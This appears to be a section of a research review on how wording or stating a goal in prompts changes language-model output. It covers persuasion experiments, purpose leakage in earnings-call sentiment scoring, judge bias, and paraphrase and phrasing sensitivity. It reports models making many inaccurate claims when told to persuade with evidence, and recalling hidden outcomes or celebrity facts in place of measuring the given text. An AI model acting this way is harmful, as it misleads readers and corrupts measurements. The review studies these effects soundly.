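There is less evidence on readers' ratings. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by El Baff and colleagues in which language models rewrote ineffective political arguments to suit liberal or conservative readers. Readers rated the rewrites as significantly more effective than the originals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for persuasion, because the models also had instructions about the audience, and a rewrite without a request for persuasion might also have improved a weak argument. The annotators in JANUS predicted how a reasonable reader would behave rather than reporting their own response.

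### When persuasive wording doesn't change decisions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, followed the effect of a persuasion prompt through to people's decisions. Their 320 participants each judged 20 people from a table of facts. Half of the participants judged whether a student would pass a class, and half whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, made their own choice and then learned whether it was right. In one condition they saw only the prediction. In the other three they also read GPT-4o's explanation of it, and these conditions differed in the instruction that produced the explanation:

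| Condition | What GPT-4o had to write |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An explanation of the prediction |
| Low persuasion | A brief explanation in a persuasive style |
| Extreme persuasion | A brief explanation in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies |

The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the experiment used only cases in which all three prompts led to the same prediction. This is close to a paired design, although the word "brief" appears in only two of the instructions. The three sets of explanations differed in persuasive language according to automated measures, including the scoring model by Pauli, Augenstein and Assent.

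Contrary to what Marusich and colleagues had expected, participants did not follow the prediction more often as the explanations became more persuasive. A neutral explanation made people follow it significantly more often than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03). The increase with the low-persuasion explanation was not significant at the usual threshold (p just under 0.09), and the effect tapered off with extreme persuasion.

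The explanations also made no detectable difference to how often participants were right (p = 0.44). This result is weak evidence about persuasion, because the explanations supported GPT-4o's prediction whether or not it was correct, so following it more often would make people right in some cases and wrong in others. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis found that the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

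Overblown prose may have made the extreme explanations less convincing. One describes a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The neutral explanations already listed reasons to believe the prediction, so the baseline was itself fairly persuasive. Participants also found out after every choice whether they had been right, and GPT-4o was wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, so they had reason to discount what it wrote. With 80 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the instruction clearly increased persuasive language without a matching change in what people did.

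### A bare goal against a prescribed method

Asking for persuasion worked better when the prompt also told the model to use an effective method. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

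The model received one of eight prompts at random. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each prescribed a strategy:

- giving many facts and pieces of evidence
- telling stories
- showing that other people agree
- appealing to the person's moral values
- drawing out the person's views before arguing, known as deep canvassing
- using the rhetoric of parliamentary debate.

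The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

The bare instruction raised agreement by 8.34 points over a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and the information prompt raised it by 10.60 points, a 27% larger effect. In direct comparisons with the bare instruction, averaged across the studies, the information prompt added 2.29 points and the next-best prompt added 1.37. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, both strategies from the literature on persuasion, did significantly worse than the bare instruction, so prescribing a method can make a model either more or less persuasive than giving it only the goal.

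The 8.34 points measure the effect of a whole persuasive conversation, not of the instruction to persuade. Isolating the instruction's effect would require some participants to discuss the same issue with a model that wasn't told to persuade. That conversation might also change opinions, because a model that answers questions about a policy usually supplies facts and arguments. The experiments do show how much a better persuasion prompt adds to a basic one.

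The figures don't transfer directly to leaflets or emails either. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. They did not report whether the information prompt would give a single message the same advantage.

### The gain from training and the cost in accuracy

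The same experiments allow a rough comparison between the effects of the prompt and further training. The researchers trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the participant's mind the most, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. In a second method, they fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table also compares two releases of GPT-4o that, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, were equal in scale and differed only in OpenAI's own later training.

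| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the bare instruction | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the two most persuasive models |
| Reward model, on two Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning, on two Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

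The right prompt thus gained about as much as the reward model did with the Llama models. With commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. The largest gain in the table comes from a developer's own training, which an ordinary user can't reproduce. Hackenburg and his co-authors report relative gains of up to 51% from training and 27% from prompting. Training and prompting can also be combined, since the reward model selected among replies to the same prompt and its gains added to the prompt's.

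In most rows, greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The information prompt included a request for high-quality facts, so the loss of accuracy was an unrequested side effect.

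The number of inaccurate claims rose even more sharply than the error rate, because the information prompt also led the models to make more claims. The March release of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Multiplying these counts by the error rates gives roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with about two for the other prompts.

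The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. In a separate condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. More likely, a model told to supply a lot of evidence makes false claims because it runs short of accurate ones.

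### Results against human experts

In a later set of studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which people chatted with a language model or a human persuader. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. In a fundraising test, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did.

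These results can't show how much a persuasion prompt contributes. In the three studies of opinions, every persuading model used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The fundraising study used a single prompt about the concrete results of a donation. No model was told only to persuade, and none discussed the same issue without a goal. The main comparison is between a prompted model and a person, so the advantage could come from the model, the prompt or both.

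In one condition, the researchers limited some models to the pace of the debaters, which cut the average message from 294 words to 55 and raised the delay before each reply from under a second to 92 seconds. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The information prompt may therefore depend heavily on the model having enough space to state facts. But the limit changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

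Participants were poor judges of the accuracy of what they were told. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So high ratings from readers would not rule out the loss of accuracy that comes with an information prompt.

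The models' effect on opinions also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues chose a different prompt for the fundraising study because earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. That research also found that a model's effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour. A charity therefore can't assume that the prompt that changes the most opinions will also raise the most money.

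## Does telling a model what its output is for bias a measurement?

Unlike people who ask a model for persuasive text, people who use one to measure something usually want the result not to depend on how it will be used. Cao and colleagues tested whether telling the model the intended use changes the result, a problem they call purpose leakage.

### The experiment

The transcripts came from earnings calls by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between January 2022 and December 2024. For each company and month, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the company's business sentiment from the latest available transcript. The baseline, goal-blind prompt contained the company's stock ticker, the month's end date and the transcript. The goal-aware prompt added only the sentence about predicting that month's stock return.

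GPT-4o-mini's training data ends on October 1, 2023, so the model could have learned how a stock performed during the first 21 months of the sample, but not during the last 15.

For each prompt, Cao and colleagues ranked the companies by score each month and divided them into fifths. They then calculated the return spread, which is the top fifth's average return minus the bottom fifth's. An investor would have earned this spread by buying the top fifth and selling the bottom fifth short, which means betting that those stocks will fall.

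| Period and prompt | Top fifth, monthly return | Bottom fifth, monthly return | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, goal-blind | 0.095% | −0.974% | 1.069% |
| Before the cutoff, goal-aware | 0.661% | −0.891% | 1.552% |
| After the cutoff, goal-blind | 2.848% | 0.609% | 2.239% |
| After the cutoff, goal-aware | 2.788% | 0.518% | 2.269% |

The added sentence raised the monthly spread by 0.48 percentage points before the cutoff and by 0.03 points after it. The gain before the cutoff was significant at the 5% level, but only in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. All of that gain came from the top group. The companies that the goal-aware scores ranked highest did better than those the goal-blind scores ranked highest, but the companies that the goal-aware scores ranked lowest did no worse than those the goal-blind scores ranked lowest.

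Cao and colleagues don't report how far the scores themselves moved. The spreads show that the sentence shifted some scores toward what later happened, but many small changes or a few large ones could have produced the same result.

### Why the cutoff matters

The goal-aware scores lost their advantage after the training cutoff, which suggests that they drew on remembered outcomes. Recall of what happened to a company can only help in months that the training data covers. Mentioning stock returns in the prompt could also have helped legitimately, by leading the model to give more weight to remarks about future orders and less to the managers' pleasantries. That advantage should have lasted past the cutoff, because calls in 2024 contained remarks about future orders too.

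Cao and colleagues also give an example from GPT-5, a later model that writes out its reasoning. They asked it to score First Republic Bank for the month ending April 28, 2023, using a call from April 24. US regulators seized the bank on May 1. With the goal-blind prompt, GPT-5 reasoned from the managers' cautious but constructive tone and scored the bank 0.3. With the goal-aware prompt, it referred in its reasoning to the period "leading up to their failure on May 1, 2023" and scored the bank −0.55. This is direct evidence of recall, but from one chosen case about a failing bank, whereas the average gain in the main experiment came from picking winners.

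### What the goal-aware score adds

A regression tests whether the goal-aware score predicts anything that the goal-blind score doesn't. Cao and colleagues converted both scores to percentile ranks within each month and subtracted the goal-blind rank from the goal-aware one. They estimated how returns varied with the goal-blind rank and with this difference, controlling for how strongly each stock moves with the market. A positive coefficient on the difference means that companies whose rank rose when the prompt disclosed the purpose later had higher returns than other companies with the same goal-blind rank.

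They repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5, whose cutoff is January 2025. In another task, they had GPT-4o-mini score how much competitive pressure a company faced, and told it in the goal-aware prompt that the score would help predict earnings per share. The coefficients in that task are negative because more competition is associated with lower earnings.

| Task | Goal-blind score, before and after | Difference, before and after | p-value for the change in the difference |
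|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and returns, GPT-4o-mini | 1.279, 1.273 | 0.682, 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Sentiment and returns, Gemini 2.5 | 1.422, 0.931 | 0.849, −0.016 | 0.047 |
| Competition and earnings, GPT-4o-mini | −0.457, −0.117 | −0.188, 0.056 | 0.055 |

In all three tasks, the difference between the scores had significant predictive power before the cutoff and none that the test could detect afterwards.

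Cao and colleagues released the paper in February 2026 with only the GPT-4o-mini experiments. In April, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, issued a version that added the Gemini results, the GPT-5 example and two tests, one with a hint about the purpose and one with an instruction to avoid hindsight. The original return spreads and coefficients stayed the same.

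Cao and colleagues also made forecasts for each period using only earlier data. After the cutoff, the accuracy of goal-aware return forecasts fell by 0.058 relative to goal-blind ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast. For earnings, the fall was 5.37, which is too large to trust. The measure divides each forecast's squared error by the squared error of a simple average, so a few companies for which the average was almost exactly right can largely determine the result.

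### Other explanations

The goal-blind spread more than doubled, so market conditions did change around the cutoff. But a change in how useful sentiment was in general would have affected both prompts, and the goal-blind coefficient for returns barely moved. A more specific explanation is harder to rule out, which is that the goal-aware prompt may have favoured a type of company that happened to do well only in the earlier period. The effect remained after controlling for company size and the ratio of accounting value to market value, so it was not simply a preference for large or expensive companies.

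Gemini could provide a better test, because the months from October 2023 to December 2024 come after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff but before Gemini's. If Gemini's goal-aware advantage continued through those months, market conditions would be a poor explanation. But the regression gives only one average for the whole period before Gemini's cutoff, so it doesn't show whether the advantage continued. It is also unclear what period after Gemini's cutoff the regression covers. The stated sample ends in December 2024, before that cutoff, and the Gemini regression has only 6% more observations than the GPT-4o-mini one, so the period after the cutoff may be very short.

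Fifteen months is a short sample for stock returns, but it is enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier estimate of 0.68. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3 for GPT-4o-mini's later coefficient. The earlier interval is wide, about 0.1 to 1.3, so a small effect that never changed would fit both periods. The p-value of 0.046 is only weak evidence against that possibility. The earnings test is weaker still because it has only about five quarters after the cutoff.

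Random variation between runs is a more serious problem for the regression. Two noisy scores for a transcript predict better than one, so a second run of the goal-blind prompt would probably also have improved the prediction. If both runs were equally noisy, the coefficient on their difference would be half the coefficient on the first score, and 0.682 is close to half of 1.279. The positive coefficient before the cutoff therefore doesn't prove that stating the purpose mattered. The return spreads are better evidence, because a second goal-blind run would have the same expected spread as the first. Noise alone also doesn't explain why the coefficient fell to zero after the cutoff.

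Cao and colleagues also did not include a control sentence about an irrelevant use. The added sentence repeats the date, which may have drawn the model toward what it had learned about that month. The extra wording itself seems less likely to be the cause. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer tried 100 very different wordings of a rating prompt, including one in Shakespearean prose, and found little effect on how well the ratings correlated with other measures. That was a different task, so it is only indirect evidence.

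### Hints and instructions to avoid hindsight

A prompt can reveal the purpose of the output without stating it directly. In one test, Cao and colleagues preceded the goal-blind prompt with a short exchange in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model replied that they do, modestly. Nothing connected this exchange to the scoring task. The coefficient on the difference was still 0.709 before the cutoff and 0.096 after it, similar to the result with the explicit sentence. The exchange didn't mention a date, so the repeated date can't fully explain the original result.

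Cao and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with a longer goal-aware prompt. They told the model to choose the score that best predicted returns, look for places where that score relied on knowledge of the stock's actual performance, and lower the score for each one. The coefficient before the cutoff fell by about 45%, to 0.373, and was significant only at the 10% level. They conclude that instructions can't fully suppress what a model learned in training.

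This test is too weak to support such a general conclusion. The prompt began by asking for the best predictor of returns, which strengthened the goal it was supposed to counteract. Some of the remaining 0.373 could also come from the ordinary benefit of a second noisy reading.

### Annotation and grading

Research on annotation, in which a model labels texts, suggests that a simple instruction can sometimes work. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about people who shared the names of 995 public figures. Some texts contained no information about the person's occupation, so the only valid label was "cannot determine". One read "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment. Luna gave the famous person's real occupation for 17.0% of the texts without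 occupational information, but never when the text used an invented control name.

Wang and Song then added single sentences to the prompt. A warning that experts would check the labels and that the project would drop inaccurate annotators raised the gap between famous and control names from 17.0 to 25.7 percentage points. A promise of a bonus for every specific label raised it to 29.3. An instruction to work fast, a rough control for adding any sentence, raised it to only 20.0.

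The warning about accuracy made the labels less valid, because GPT-5.6 Luna added facts that were true of the celebrity but not in the text. About 98% of these unsupported labels were factually correct, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not reveal the problem. The goal-aware sentiment scores have a similar fault, because facts the model recalls from outside the transcript can make a score predict returns better but measure the transcript less accurately.

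The effect depends on the model and the text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never filled in an occupation from memory, regardless of which sentence was added. When the text explicitly contradicted what the models had learned in training about the celebrity, all three followed the text. An earnings call does not determine an exact sentiment score, so models may rely more on memory when scoring one than when reading a plain statement of someone's job.

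Adding a one-sentence reminder that the person was not the famous namesake reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported occupation labels to zero, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. But the reminder also lowered accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% when a text did indicate the person's gender. Wang and Song tested these remedies with the standard prompt but not together with the warning or the bonus, so they may not work when either is present. Hiding a company's identity would also be harder, because an earnings call is full of product names, executives and financial figures.

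The evidence on grading is less consistent. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judge models what would happen to the model they were grading. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, marked 33.1% of borderline answers from the HarmBench safety test as unsafe. That figure fell to 23.3% when the prompt added that high-scoring models would go to millions of users. On another safety test, WildGuard, the same message raised the share marked unsafe from 34.9% to 37.2%. The paper's averages also don't match its detailed results, so it doesn't establish that such messages generally make judges more lenient.

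Other context can shift a judge's scores too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave judges details such as an earlier score and the number of previous attempts, which shifted scores by up to 0.71 standard deviations. In the cases they examined closely, adding these details shifted scores much more than changing the value of the earlier score did. A control sentence should therefore look as official as the disclosed purpose.

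### When to withhold the purpose

Cao and colleagues recommend leaving the output's later use out of the prompt when the aim is a neutral measurement, and testing the scores on data the model could not have seen in training. Their result with the earlier exchange means the purpose should also stay out of the conversation history and any stored memory.

Withholding the purpose does not eliminate recall. The goal-blind prompt still identified the company and asked about its sentiment for a particular month, not just the tone of the transcript. In the competition task, even the goal-blind score predicted less well after the cutoff, though the change was not significant at the 5% level.

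Telling a model what its output is for is legitimate when the purpose determines what a good answer contains. A summary of an earnings call for a lender should cover the company's debts, which a summary for the company's marketing team could leave out. Someone who wants a forecast should ask for one, a use that Cao and colleagues distinguish from measurement. If a measurement concerns only part of a document, such as the managers' remarks about demand, the prompt can name that part without explaining what the score is for.

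Leakage is less of a problem for an investor forecasting future returns, because the model can't recall what hasn't happened yet. But past performance can still mislead an investor who uses it to choose a prompt. In this experiment, the goal-aware prompt would have appeared to add almost half a percentage point a month, and nearly all of that gain would have disappeared once the investor started using it.

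## How much does the wording of the goal matter?

Rewording a goal can change the request itself or only its phrasing. "Increase enrolment among young families" narrows the goal, "increase enrolment as much as possible" asks for the largest possible increase, and "increase enrolment by explaining the savings" adds a method. The output should change when the request does. It should barely change if the user writes "raise enrolment" instead, adds "please" or puts the goal in a bulleted list. If changes in phrasing like these do affect the output much, the user can't tell how much of a result came from the goal and how much from its phrasing.

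*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a way to test AI shopping agents that separates changes in meaning from changes in wording. Five standing instructions give the agent increasing freedom, from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". Another 24 versions paraphrase a single instruction, and eight more change only details unrelated to permission, such as the order of clauses. A reliable agent would buy more freely as the five instructions loosen and behave the same across the other 32 versions.

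### Paraphrase and tone

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open-weight models sort 4,000 short news texts into four categories. The prompt also required the answer in JSON, a format that programs can read, with the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases from the text. They wrote four versions of the prompt and ran each three times.

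Seven of the eight models chose the same category for 83% to 96% of the texts when the prompt was paraphrased. When the original prompt was repeated, they chose the same category all three times for 88% to 98% of the texts, so paraphrasing added little to the ordinary variation between runs. The eighth model, Olmo-3-7B, was consistent on only 34% of the texts with an unchanged prompt, so its results are little help in judging the effect of wording.

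The format was less stable. The table gives the share of answers that contained readable JSON for three of the models.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 15% | 28% | 96% |

The paraphrases weren't quite equivalent, though. The original and paraphrase 2 require the three phrases to form a list, while paraphrases 1 and 3 ask only for three phrases. Qwen2.5 failed on exactly those last two versions, and in the failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, it wrote the phrases one after another instead of as a list. Some of its apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from the missing instruction. This explanation doesn't fit Llama 3, which usually failed on paraphrase 2 and succeeded on paraphrase 3.

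A choice among four categories leaves little room for variation, so this task could miss changes that would appear in longer texts. In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, Sotic and Kamps (2025) rewrote open questions about values in nine styles and gave them to GPT-4.1. The same model then rated how similar each answer was to its answer to the original question, from 0 (completely different) to 5 (the same in meaning). The average was lowest, at 3.11, for questions full of jargon and for those encouraging a quick, intuitive answer, and highest, at 3.67, for questions that gave the model a role. Politeness made little difference on this measure. Polite questions averaged 3.50 and aggressive ones 3.39, a gap far smaller than the variation among individual scores.

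For one question, the model had to rank six social values. It responded to the aggressive version with a reordered list that left out the explanations in the original answer. It responded to the polite version with several possible sets of priorities instead of a single ranking.

It's easy to read too much into these scores. Sotic and Kamps don't report how similar two answers to the same unaltered question are, and on a question of values that score could also be about 3.5. Several of their styles also change the request, since a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning ought to get a different answer from one asking for a snap judgement. GPT-4.1 itself rated the jargon-filled questions furthest in meaning from the originals.

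### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Earlier work suggested that models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. In *The Language of Prompting* (2023), Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova found that changes in grammatical mood, tense and choice of synonym could affect how well a model did a task. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found similar effects from formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. *POSIX* (2024) then proposed an index of this sensitivity, covering only rewordings that keep the prompt's intent.

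*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from how researchers scored the answers. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or search its reply for an exact string. If a new wording leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", a scorer that searches for "B" marks a correct answer wrong.

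Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when they scored answers by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model decided whether each written answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. A carefully written program for checking mathematical answers gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the large variation came from rigid scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

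Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human annotators checked a sample and found that for 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was only 52%. The models always chose the most likely next token in these tests, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the changes.

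Other recent results are mixed. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the test questions themselves were paraphrased. This consistent loss could mean that the models had seen the original questions in training or that the paraphrases left something out. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas, such as one about rain falling on a watercolour and on a dog in a waterproof coat, and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.

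None of these studies tests older and newer models on the same reworded prompts, so they don't establish whether sensitivity to wording has fallen. They also mostly score correctness or a choice between options, whereas a stated goal usually concerns a less clearly defined quality. For example, two leaflets about a knee operation can both be accurate while one is much more reassuring.

### Positive and negative phrasing

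A text of medium length satisfies "do not be long" but not "be brief", so comparing the two instructions does not isolate the effect of negative phrasing. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, avoided this problem by using an exact target. They gave 13 models 100 short factual requests that each had to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and worded the rule in several ways. A program counted the words in the whole reply, so the score did not depend on how strictly someone read the answer.

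The table shows how often 11 of the models complied. Zhan and colleagues left out two Gemini models whose recorded outputs almost always failed.

| Wording of the rule | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
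| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

Negative phrasing can't be the whole explanation, because the wording in the top row has a double negative and did as well as the plain instruction. Results also differed among positive wordings. In a comparison on nine models, the plain instruction scored 54.9%, a longer positive version 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" only 36.7%. Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to a combination of length, the position of the number, sentence structure and negation.

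Their results also fit a simpler pattern, which they didn't test. Every wording with the phrase "exactly N words" had higher compliance than every wording without it, whether the wordings were positive or negative. That phrase is probably common in training data. Few people would write "Use no word count except N", which had the lowest compliance, at 18.7%.

Strict scoring exaggerates some failures because a reply one word too long counts the same as one fifty words too long. But near misses don't explain the whole difference, since replies missed the target by an average of 0.7 words with the plain instruction and 3.0 words with the worst wording in the table. The instructions were also clear to people. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet this wording lowered compliance by 12 points.

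The effect of the "avoid" wording depended on the rule. When the reply had to contain a keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77% with the positive wording to 44% with the "avoid" wording, and the usual mistake was to leave the keyword out. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance fell only from 89% to 81%. When the reply had to be strict JSON, compliance was highest with the "avoid" wording, at 21% against 13%.

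Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, studied phrasing in longer tasks. Coding agents are language models that edit and run software, and they read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. In 86 tasks, the researchers added a rule to this file requiring a short marker comment in every Python function the agent wrote or changed. An agent would be very unlikely to add this marker unprompted, so the compliance rate roughly equals the rule's effect.

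| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify… without…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, followed the rule in under 2% of sessions whatever the wording. The prohibition did much worse than the direct rule on Sonnet 5, but on Opus 5 the difference was not statistically significant. The conditional wording did worse than the direct one on all three models in the table. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to overlook a rule if it first has to judge whether the rule applies.

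The version with a reason directly tests the effect of adding a purpose to an instruction. The reason given was that an audit system uses the marker to identify functions an agent has touched. Adding it made no difference on Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points on Sonnet 5, and tripled compliance on gpt-oss-120b from a very low level. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one text for each style, so some of these differences may come from the particular sentences. Their results still make it risky to assume that a wording chosen on one model will suit another. Opus 5, the more capable of the two Claude models, was also less sensitive to wording. The gap between its best and worst wordings was 14 points, compared with 54 for Sonnet 5.

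An instruction can work better if it gives the model an alternative instead of only a prohibition. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examined models given a persona with a certain attitude to risk. The persona also changed their answers to questions unrelated to risk. An instruction that limited the persona's scope and supplied a default for everything else curbed more of these side effects than one that only forbade them. However, in one forced-choice task, it contained the persona's influence in only three of five measurable cases.

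### Encouragement

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested encouragement on a task with a measurable goal. The model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height, so a careful model would take several readings and average them.

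Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. They first tested how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. From this they calculated how tall a tower the model could build if it made full use of that ability. The score places actual performance on a scale from random choice to full use:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

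where each $R$ is an average result, here a tower height. If random choices gave towers of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability gave 17 cm, and the model actually built towers of 16 cm, the score would be 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues used the system message to tell Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one test and "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" in another. The encouragement improved its towers and the discouragement made them worse, most clearly with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its ability to measure allowed.

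A general call for effort doesn't specify what is going wrong. The models typically took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. An instruction to measure each block five times would address that directly, but it would also prescribe the method. For the harder tasks, which required dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement the model thought of might not be the best.

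The result comes from one model, queried in spring 2025, on one task. The experiment had no control sentence of equal length and unrelated to effort, but the two messages had opposite effects, so extra words alone are unlikely to explain the result. Urging a model on can also backfire, as promising a bonus for specific labels did in Wang and Song's annotation experiment.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

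In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) found that text unrelated to a task can steer a model's answers. They tested four open-weight models on behaviours such as always choosing the first option, giving a wrong answer or answering a maths problem with an even number. In 23 of 36 comparisons, an unrelated prompt produced the behaviour more often than a direct command did.

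Many of those wins were narrow, and the comparison favoured the unrelated prompts because Batorski and colleagues had selected them for their effect, while each command was a single plain sentence. For number tasks, direct commands worked far better than unrelated prompts on the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, which gave a prime number in 66% of answers when told to and in 15% with an unrelated prompt. The effects generally transferred poorly to other models and benchmarks.

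Even so, the finding weakens the common inference that when a model's output shifts to suit a stated goal, the model understood the goal and acted on it. If leaflets become more reassuring after the clinic adds "encourage bookings", that change alone doesn't establish that the meaning of the goal caused it, because a prompt can shift an output in a particular direction without its content explaining why.

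Further comparisons can strengthen or weaken that explanation. If the meaning matters, paraphrases of the goal should shift the leaflets by similar amounts, and "discourage bookings" should shift them the other way. The specificity of the shift also matters. Batorski and colleagues found that prompts made mostly of meaningless characters were about as effective as readable unrelated prompts at changing overall accuracy, but less effective at making models always choose the first option. In JANUS, the goal-conditioned summaries reworded individual drawbacks to suit the institution's aim, which is hard to explain as a reaction to stray features of the prompt.

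### One goal in five wordings

An example of the desired text can also specify a goal, but the model may copy the example's length, topic or vocabulary. Zhan, Tsuchida, Everitt and their colleagues all varied instructions without adding examples, so their results don't show how stating a goal alone compares with stating it and giving an example.

The table below shows how the clinic could separate such effects for its leaflets about a knee operation. The percentages are invented. As in the earlier example, 10% of the leaflets open with reassurance when the prompt states no goal.

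| Wording | Reassuring openings | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare goal: "The clinic wants the leaflet to encourage bookings." | 29% | Against no goal: the total effect of adding the sentence |
| Paraphrase: "The clinic hopes the leaflet will lead more patients to book." | 23% | Against the bare goal: sensitivity to phrasing, which should be small |
| Negative: "The clinic does not want the leaflet to discourage bookings." | 14% | Against the bare goal: negative phrasing mixed with a weaker request, because a neutral leaflet would comply |
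| Encouragement: the bare goal, then "Really go for it." | 34% | Against the bare goal: the encouragement and four extra words |
| Example: the bare goal, then a reassuring opening from a leaflet about another operation | 62% | Against the bare goal: the example, including any phrases the model copies from it |

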